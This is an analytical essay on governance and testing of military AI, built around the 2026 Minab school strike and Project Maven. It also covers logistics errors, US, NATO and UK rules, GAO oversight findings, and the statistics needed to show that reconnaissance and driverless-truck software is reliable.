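On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Two missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other reports put the death toll at 175 or more.

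There is strong evidence of an intelligence error, and some of it is public. The school grounds belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school, as The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* noted in its summary of the first news reports. In March several news organisations reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that US forces had struck the school by mistake. According to the New York Times, the forces had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

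Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later gave a partial account of what happened. They said the site was still listed as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, so these details depend on the officials' word.

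AI's role is less certain. The same officials say the uncorrected record went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. In their view, some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this.

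Palantir replied that nothing shows its software caused the strike, and that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in that data. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

The school was already labelled as military in the record, and none of these accounts describes software mistaking it for a base. The officials allege that people relied on the software to check the label, but the supplier says that was never its job. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had then verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The answer could change how much blame falls on AI, but it would not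 change the error in the record.

Other safeguards had weakened. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to take hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven it took several minutes. Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school site, though the review was optional and might not have caught the error. The Pentagon's inspector general partly confirmed these cuts on the record in May, finding that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

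Minab is a counterexample to the premise that people can correct reconnaissance errors in time. The military had more than six years after the analyst's note to fix the record, but the note never reached the relevant database. A shortage of time did make people less likely to notice the error in the final days.

The case also offers some support for automation. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. This check would have had a good chance of flagging the school, which online maps already labelled. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with it says it has already caught some anomalies.

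There is little sign so far that AI makes targeting safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, though that alone doesn't show that the software was the cause. In other cases, it may be impossible to tell whether AI contributed to the harm. When pressed about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which argues for limits on such systems.

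The Pentagon opened its formal investigation on 13 March under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

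By then, officials said, the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told reporters that senior officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out "when the time comes" (translated from Russian), according to *Хегсет* (2026) by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. On 22 November the causes were still undisclosed, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news summary that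 draws on The Atlantic.

### Logistics errors that cost lives

A logistics error can kill people even when no one orders a strike. Suppose two aid stations need blood and the depot has 40 units. Allocation software divides the blood according to the casualties each station has reported in the past two days. Jamming has blocked all reports from the eastern station, and the software treats missing reports as zero casualties. It sends 35 units to the western station and five to the eastern one.

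A dispatcher could catch this by asking why a station in the middle of a battle has no wounded. A simple rule could catch it too, by holding any allocation that depends on missing data until someone has tried to reach the station. Once the truck has left, the unit can still prevent the harm if

time to notice + time to resupply < time until the stock runs out.

The eastern station uses its five units in two hours. The depot needs an hour to notice and three more to deliver, so the blood arrives two hours late and patients may die in the meantime. If the station had kept another ten units in reserve, its stock would have lasted six hours at the same rate, and the second delivery would have arrived in time. A four-hour wait would hardly matter for a generator with two days of fuel. How long ammunition lasts depends on the enemy, so an allocation that looks safe in the morning may not be safe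 by noon.

Logistics software can also influence a decision to use force. Suppose the depot's records wrongly show that one of three battalions has no ammunition. Staff officers drop every plan that relies on that battalion, and the commander chooses an air strike from the plans that remain. The software has narrowed the commander's options much as a target-ranking program would, even though it has never handled a target. The blood and ammunition cases are invented and do not indicate how often such errors happen.

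### Sorting systems by weapon or by consequence

An armed force that wants to give some systems more autonomy than others can sort them by whether they are armed. Alternatively, it can sort them by what their output triggers and whether people can undo the harm if that output is wrong.

| Output | What happens next | Can people undo the harm? | Sorted by weapon | Sorted by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
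| Next week's fuel forecast | A quartermaster reviews the order | Usually, with another delivery | Unarmed | Low |
| "Rocket launcher" label sent to the truck | The truck takes the ridge road | Yes, apart from a needless detour | Unarmed | Low |
| The same label on a target list | A commander may order a strike | No | Unarmed | High |
| Blood allocation | A truck leaves with the blood | Not if a station runs out first | Unarmed | High |
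| Steering commands for an armed robot, unloaded and on a closed test track | The robot drives round the track | Usually, with a repair | Armed | Low |

Sorting systems by whether they carry a weapon has advantages. An inspector can see whether a vehicle has a gun, and the answer doesn't depend on who uses the vehicle or when. Officials know it before they buy the system, and a commander in a hurry can't dispute it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems starts from this distinction. The rule also means that a fuel forecast doesn't have to get the scrutiny that a missile needs. On enforcement, War on the Rocks argues that governments can ban or restrict a physical weapon far more easily than a judgement made as part of a process.

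Classifying systems by whether they are armed puts the database behind the Minab strike in the same class as next week's fuel forecast. Wood and colleagues write that a system alone rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Classifying by task is only a little better. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* lists logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting as tasks with varying levels of risk, but risk also varies within logistics, which includes both blood allocation and fuel forecasting.

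Consequences also matter for a technical reason, because they determine how sensitive the drone's software should be. In route planning, a missed launcher could lead to the loss of the unit's truck, while a false alarm delays it by half an hour. Engineers will therefore set the software to report anything it rates as at least 30% likely to be a launcher. That threshold would be reckless for a target list, where a false alarm can kill civilians. Software that is well designed for route planning can therefore be dangerous when a commander uses it to select targets, even if its code is unchanged.

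Sorting by consequence has its own weaknesses. Almost any military output contributes to somebody's death if one follows its effects far enough, so someone has to decide how many steps to count. The people who judge the consequences may be the ones who want the system in service quickly. The risk can also change after approval. The drone's labels are low-risk while only the truck uses them, but they stop being low-risk once another office connects the shared map to its planning software, perhaps without telling the drone unit.

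A force can deal with part of this by classifying connections as well as systems. Whoever links the map to the target list would have to show that the labels are good enough for that purpose, that the original video stays attached, and that corrections reach every copy. Each new link would take longer to add, and the check won't catch a person who reads a symbol off one screen and types it into another. Classifying connections can work alongside the simpler test, with strict requirements for every weapon and further ones for unarmed systems whose errors people can't undo. For a site like the school in Minab, the force would have to check the record's age and look for notes in other systems before adding the record to the list of potential targets.

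## Which rules apply when the system carries no weapon?

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to "Unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", however autonomous they are. This exclusion covers the drone and the truck on the supply road. The directive also excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", such as the software that puts the drone's reports on a shared map.

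The 2012 version of the directive referred to "manned and unmanned platforms", which the 2023 version changed to armed platforms. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, read the change as clarifying that the directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

### What the drone and the truck escape

If the unit mounts a machine gun on the truck, with software that tracks targets for the gunner, the directive applies. The truck's owners must then verify and validate the system, test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests. Relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources. If the gun could also choose and engage targets without further human input, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. A few uses, such as supervised defence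 of a base against a sudden attack, are exempt from this approval. If the unit removes the gun, the directive no longer imposes any of these duties.

Whether the directive covers recognition software can depend on whether the drone running it is armed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones already selected, so it covers a program that does this on an armed drone. If an unarmed drone runs the same program and sends the label to a missile battery 30 kilometres away, the directive excludes the drone. That exclusion is open to some argument, because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the system. A scout drone might count as related equipment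 if it only ever aims one launcher, but it hardly could if its reports go to dozens of users.

Even for weapons, the directive may not cover errors that begin in reconnaissance. It lists a broad range of possible causes of failure, including jamming, decoys and human error. But it treats minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The commander who strikes the farmer's water tanker intended to hit that vehicle but was wrong about what it was. A lawyer could argue that the definition applies because she never intended to attack a civilian vehicle, but a tester checking whether the missile hit the vehicle she chose would record a success.

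### Has the revised directive appeared?

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised directive had become public by 2 December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, set out the deadlines for a new headquarters that is to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, but a new directive was not among them. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

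Some analysts want the update to cover more than the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* more cautiously recommends keeping the existing categories and clarifying where newer systems belong, such as AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander.

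In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, relying on aircraft reconnaissance that is 20 minutes old. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A commander selected the formation, as the directive requires for a semi-autonomous weapon, but it is uncertain whether that choice still covers each tank the swarm finds in the area.

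If people still made the final choice of target, the CSIS proposal would change less than it seems to. Software that only nominates targets would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system under the directive's present categories, and such systems don't need senior approval. The software would still need testing, monitoring and a legal review, and for a system like Maven those duties might matter more than the three signatures that senior approval requires. It is hard to decide which other inputs the proposal should cover, because the database that listed the Minab school as military also fed the target list, as weather reports do.

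### When would a legal review reach reconnaissance software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define "means" or "method", but both are wider terms than "weapon".

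Recognition software inside a missile is part of a weapon, so the legal review of weapons covers it. The review plainly does not cover a program that forecasts fuel demand. Software that finds targets for a separate weapon is harder to classify. If a headquarters adopts a procedure in which a program nominates targets and commanders approve them within minutes, there is good reason to call that procedure a method of warfare, because it is a way of fighting and a fault in the program can send an attack to the wrong place. However, soldiers have always found targets with maps and binoculars, which nobody expects to undergo legal review. Whether or not the software is reviewed, the commander must obey the law on attacks, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

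The comparison with binoculars is much weaker when the commander has only the program's label and cannot look for herself. A sensible test would therefore be whether the armed force designed or adopted the software to select targets, and whether its output can lead to a strike without independent evidence.

Article 36 requires no review while the drone's labels only steer the supply truck. Once another office connects the shared map to the software that plans strikes, the force has adopted something new, even though no code has changed. A lawyer reviewing that connection would need to know how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and in what weather, because an attack must be directed at a military objective. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon acquires or modifies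 an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Recent US policy on sensors runs against a broad reading of "means". On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Those terms come from the September version, and Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

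A light review is reasonable for a microphone that detects propeller noise and alerts a guard, but less so if its signal goes straight to an automatic gun. The memo also directs officials to reuse another service's test results when a commander faces the same threat, and to grant interim approvals while longer-term documentation is completed if testing suggests low or manageable risk. Reusing results avoids duplicate work, but the earlier results may not hold in that commander's operating conditions.

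### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI apply whether or not a system carries a weapon. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Secretary of Defense adopted them for the department's AI capabilities in a memorandum on 21 February 2020. Directive 3000.09 reproduces them and applies them to weapons.

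"Traceable" means that relevant staff understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This requirement concerns development, so a supplier could meet it without logging what the truck's planner did.

The principle of reliability requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department to test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. If officers took this literally, it would serve much of the same purpose as the check on connections between systems. Warning the truck about vehicles and nominating vehicles for attack are different uses, so evidence from testing the first would not be enough to support the second. But the principle sets no error rate, and someone could define a use loosely enough to cover both, such as "support situational awareness".

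Under the "governable" principle, the department must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A stop button at the depot can't switch off a truck that is out of radio contact.

In 2021 the Pentagon added six Responsible AI tenets on how the department should organise itself to follow the principles. They stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed an official review of the subject, told the station that the tenets are "not a department instruction" but something the department has signalled that people should implement, a description that includes no means of stopping a programme that ignores them.

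### The strategy, memorandum and software guidance of 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed and calls for an "AI-first" force across all components. It covers unarmed systems too, since most of the department's work involves no weapon. A faster schedule leaves less time for whatever checks the principles imply.

The June memorandum has more legal force within the government. It directs agencies to assure that all AI they adopt for national security is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to the engineering definition but leaves out the probability and length of time needed to test a system against it. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions,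 which is a demanding standard for a camera in dust.

The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting civil liberties and for keeping AI from being used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It does not mention wrong labels on a target list.

The memorandum's public text also contains no duty to log what a system did. It defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing technical malfunctions, but the term appears in none of its orders. The closest provision to a record-keeping rule requires that suppliers be unable to change an AI system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. An armed force that enforced this would at least know about each significant change to the truck's planner. Agencies must follow the memorandum, but it creates no rights that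 outsiders could enforce in court.

As Mondaq noted, it also "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum and its attached guidance. A replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, and standard methods for testing such systems were due for official review within 120. A classified annex was also due, so the public memorandum may not contain all the rules.

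Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, effective 8 September. The guidance concerns the use of AI in developing software. If AI helped to write the truck's planner, a record of the model, its version and the datasets used would let engineers look for the same fault in other programs from the same source. That record would not show which reports the truck received on the morning it took the wrong road.

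### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the Pentagon's and apply to military AI in general, so they cover reconnaissance programs. Allies have made a political commitment to follow them, but NATO has no court that could enforce them. The traceability principle calls for AI that people can appropriately understand through review methods, sources and procedures, so it too concerns development more than operational logs.

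Part 1 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 publication on dependable AI, is a directive that people working for the ministry must follow. It covers AI across defence, armed or not, so it fits the supply road better than Directive 3000.09 does. It is still internal policy, however, and the ministry checks its own compliance. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it as treaty law.

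| Rule | Does it cover the unarmed drone and truck? | Does it bind? | Which traceability does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | No | Yes, within the Pentagon | Mainly development, with some data collection after fielding |
| Article 36 | Only if their software counts as a means or method of warfare | Yes, for states in the protocol | Neither expressly |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | As department policy | Development |
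| Responsible AI tenets | Yes | No, the department only expects people to follow them | Neither directly; they stress verification and monitoring |
| January 2026 strategy | Yes | It sets the department's priorities | Its priority is speed |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Yes, for agencies | Neither directly, but agencies must know of material changes |
| September 2026 software guidance | Where AI helped to write their software | In effect within the Pentagon | Development is its subject |
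| NATO principles | Yes | Politically | Mainly development |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, within the ministry | Mainly development |

These rules give limited help to a unit that wants to know why its truck took a closed road. The unit would do better to require logging in the truck's contract.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own principles?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined how the Pentagon was putting Responsible AI into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, puts the number of AI uses reported across the department at 378 in February. The auditors surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one use each. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself.

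Most respondents reported at least initial steps towards following the six tenets. But four of the ten told GAO their system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ. This could mean the requirements conflicted with the tenets or left them out. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported the answer as "no requirements" matching the tenets, which suggests the requirements left them out.

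An omission at this stage can last for the life of the system. If the specification omits monitoring or auditability, the system can pass every verification test without having either. Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody might notice how the drone's software performs in dust on the supply road.

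Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Developers should look for risks, so finding them is not necessarily a bad sign. The other four may have safer systems, or may not have looked hard enough. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten selected uses out of 378 cannot show how common any of these problems is, and the answers came from the people responsible for the work.

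The evidence about the oversight office is firmer because it consists of counts of posts and tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts (about 45%) in the Pentagon's plan for carrying out Responsible AI were still incomplete. The delay also affects weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with that plan and uses its definition of "robust AI".

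A working council meant to help components with common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four components said that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council has met again since, but without a charter defining its duties or how often it should meet.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write the charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials in the chief AI office had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring under a new parent organisation. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two earlier recommendations, which were to specify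 which organisations handle particular AI duties and to give someone a deadline for identifying the department's AI workforce.

Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, testing helps a force to field systems that work and teaches operators where those systems fail, so it serves the January strategy's aim of faster adoption. Testing also takes time, and a programme manager with a delivery date faces the delay months before anyone sees the benefit. The division responsible for the whole department has three people, so most programme managers will have to weigh testing against their deadlines without its help.

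## How much evidence would show that such a system is reliable?

To test a supplier's claim that a driverless truck is "99.9% reliable", the fuel unit needs to know the task, what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, the duration and the confidence level, which expresses how strongly the trials support the figure. For example, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that, on two-hour runs along the supply road in dry weather with radio gaps of up to 20 minutes, the truck enters a blocked or closed road on fewer than 1 run in 1,000.

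Failure needs a careful definition. A truck that parks whenever its data look doubtful will never enter a closed road, but it will deliver little fuel, so the unit needs a separate figure for late deliveries. Small risks also add up over repeated runs. A truck that fails on 1 run in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences, and a unit might accept 1 failed run in 100 for routine fuel but not for blood.

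### How many runs without a failure?

The simplest test is to run the truck many times and see whether it ever fails. Let p be the chance that it fails on one run. If the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants a truck this bad to have only a small chance of passing, no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

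n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The truck must complete 2,995 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails (n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, rounded up).

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
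| Below 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit, a truck must complete about 3 divided by that limit trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. The 95% means that a truck with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test by luck only about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the truck is good enough.

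At two runs a day, one truck would need just over four years to finish. The unit could settle for the weaker claim of 1 in 100, which takes only 299 clean runs. It could also count other evidence, such as simulator runs. If everyone agrees that the simulator results are worth 1,000 clean runs on the road, only 1,995 real runs remain. But a simulator that doesn't reproduce the valley's dust deserves much less credit, and the statistics can't determine how much less.

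An evaluator can rate a system highly on the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity without doing any of this counting. The scale, technology readiness levels, runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want to add five criteria for AI, including "justified confidence", which requires statistical evidence from a range of scenarios. They accept that gathering this evidence may take thousands of simulated sorties and delay deployment, but argue that failure in combat would be worse. That argument is more plausible for a target list than for a fuel forecast.

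### One failure, ten trucks and a new version

If the truck takes a closed road once during the 2,995 runs, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 1 run in 630 fails. If the unit had decided beforehand to allow one failure, it would have needed 4,742 runs to support the original claim. The unit can't wait for a failure and then extend the test to 4,742 runs, because that gives the truck two chances to pass. A truck that fails on exactly 1 run in 1,000 would pass this extended test 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%.

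The supplier may argue that the failure shouldn't count because engineers have found and fixed its cause. That may be fair, but the fixed truck runs a new version of the software. The old runs are evidence about the new version only if the engineers can show that the fix changed nothing else that matters.

Using more trucks shortens the test, but perhaps by less than the number of trucks suggests. Ten trucks that each make one run a day complete 3,000 runs in 300 days. But they share a planner and map, and dust affects all of them on the same day. If the ten always succeed or fail together, the unit has only 300 independent results, enough for a claim of 1 in 100. Real fleets fall somewhere between this and full independence. As a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely results within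 a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With ten trucks and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones.

Frequent updates can make the original claim impossible to support by driving alone. Ten trucks that each make two runs a day complete about 600 runs in a month. If none fails, the unit can claim a failure rate below 1 in 200. But if the supplier installs an update every month that could change the trucks' behaviour in any way, the count restarts each time and no version reaches 2,995 runs. The unit could ask for fewer updates, but known faults would then stay in the trucks for longer.

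The count should also continue after the trials, because roads and enemies change even when the software doesn't. The GAO survey found that the people responsible for an AI system don't always know whether anyone will be monitoring it.

### When nearly every vehicle is harmless

The drone has a different statistical problem. Suppose 1 vehicle in 1,000 on the valley road is hostile. The drone's software detects 95% of hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the results would on average be:

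| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alerts are right, or about 8.7%. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, meaning the share of vehicles that are hostile, then

share of alerts that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

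The same software looks far better in a laboratory. If half the vehicles in the test images are hostile, 99% of its alerts are right. If 1 vehicle in 10 on the road is hostile, as might happen during an enemy advance, 91% are right. An officer who moves the drone from the front to a quiet rear area therefore gets much less trustworthy alerts, even though the software has not changed and still performs as specified.

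For half the alerts on the quiet road to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates as the first can improve accuracy more, provided the two make mistakes independently. About 90% of the vehicles that both flag would then be hostile, though requiring both to agree would miss nearly 1 hostile vehicle in 10. The second sensor adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes, such as identifying a water tanker as a launcher.

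The detection rate is also hard to measure when targets are rare. If the drone finds 19 of 20 hostile vehicles in a test, its measured detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Testers would have to film about 20,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic on the road to see 20 hostile ones. They will usually park their own vehicles in view instead, and these may be easier to spot than vehicles whose crews are trying to hide.

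A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the difference between detecting a vehicle and knowing that it is hostile. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. About 300 metres from his compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the three people in the vehicle. The survivor, who lost his right arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

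A recognition test would have counted the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle. The software had found something people overlooked, as its developers wanted. The error was treating the vehicle as a threat, and a figure for how well software finds vehicles doesn't measure that step. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, but an error rate can't be calculated from one strike.

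### Scores that mean what they appear to mean

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each label, such as 80% for "lorry". The scores are calibrated if about 80% of the labels that score 80% are right, and likewise for every other score. To check this, engineers sort the labels into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that were right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of labels in each band.

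Calibration can be excellent on average but poor in particular operating conditions. The drone's software averages about 94% accuracy on its test set but only 60% in dust. If it gave every label a score of 94%, its expected calibration error on that set would be close to zero, but the score would be 34 points too high in dust. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each operating condition.

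The correct score also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on images in which half the vehicles are hostile, and it gives one vehicle a 90% chance of being hostile. Where only 1 vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, the same image should get a score below 1%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but a unit that has just arrived in a valley doesn't know it.

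If the scores are good enough, the software can abstain by reporting "unknown" instead of guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are dusty. The drone's software makes about 58 mistakes if it labels every image. If it abstains on the dusty ones, it makes 18 mistakes on the other 900 and leaves 100 for an analyst. The supplier should then report both the 98% accuracy and the 90% coverage, because software could reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

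Abstention works badly when the hard cases arrive together. On a day of continuous dust, the analyst receives all 1,000 images. If the radio is down, the truck receives only "unknown" and still has to choose a road, so the unit must decide beforehand what the truck should do. Abstention also fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, as it may with a good decoy.

### Desert, jungle and snow

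Published figures from Project Maven show how much a system's recognition rate can depend on where it is used. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the project's first deployed algorithm searched video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones in the Middle East. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

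In later tests, the Maven software identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere.

The sharpest drop appears in Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An evaluator who combined equal numbers of images from Afghanistan and the Philippines would report a 50% success rate, which would mislead users in both countries.

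These figures are historical and come from different models and tasks, so the fall from 80% to 60% does not mean that Maven got worse. The accounts also leave out false-alarm rates, which are needed to work out how many alerts were right. NGA's more recent public figures cover speed and the number of detections, but not false alarms.

Testing can also hide this kind of weakness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train its software on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. After each trial, they adjust the software to do better there. It gradually becomes specialised for the test site and may do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

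Repeated adjustment weakens the statistical evidence even for the test site. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the truck's planner, each of which fails on 1 run in 100, and give each version 299 runs. Any single version has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 64%. If the supplier shows the unit only that version, the unit will think it has 95% confidence when the real figure is about 36%. A fresh trial of the chosen version, on a road the developers haven't used, would fix this.

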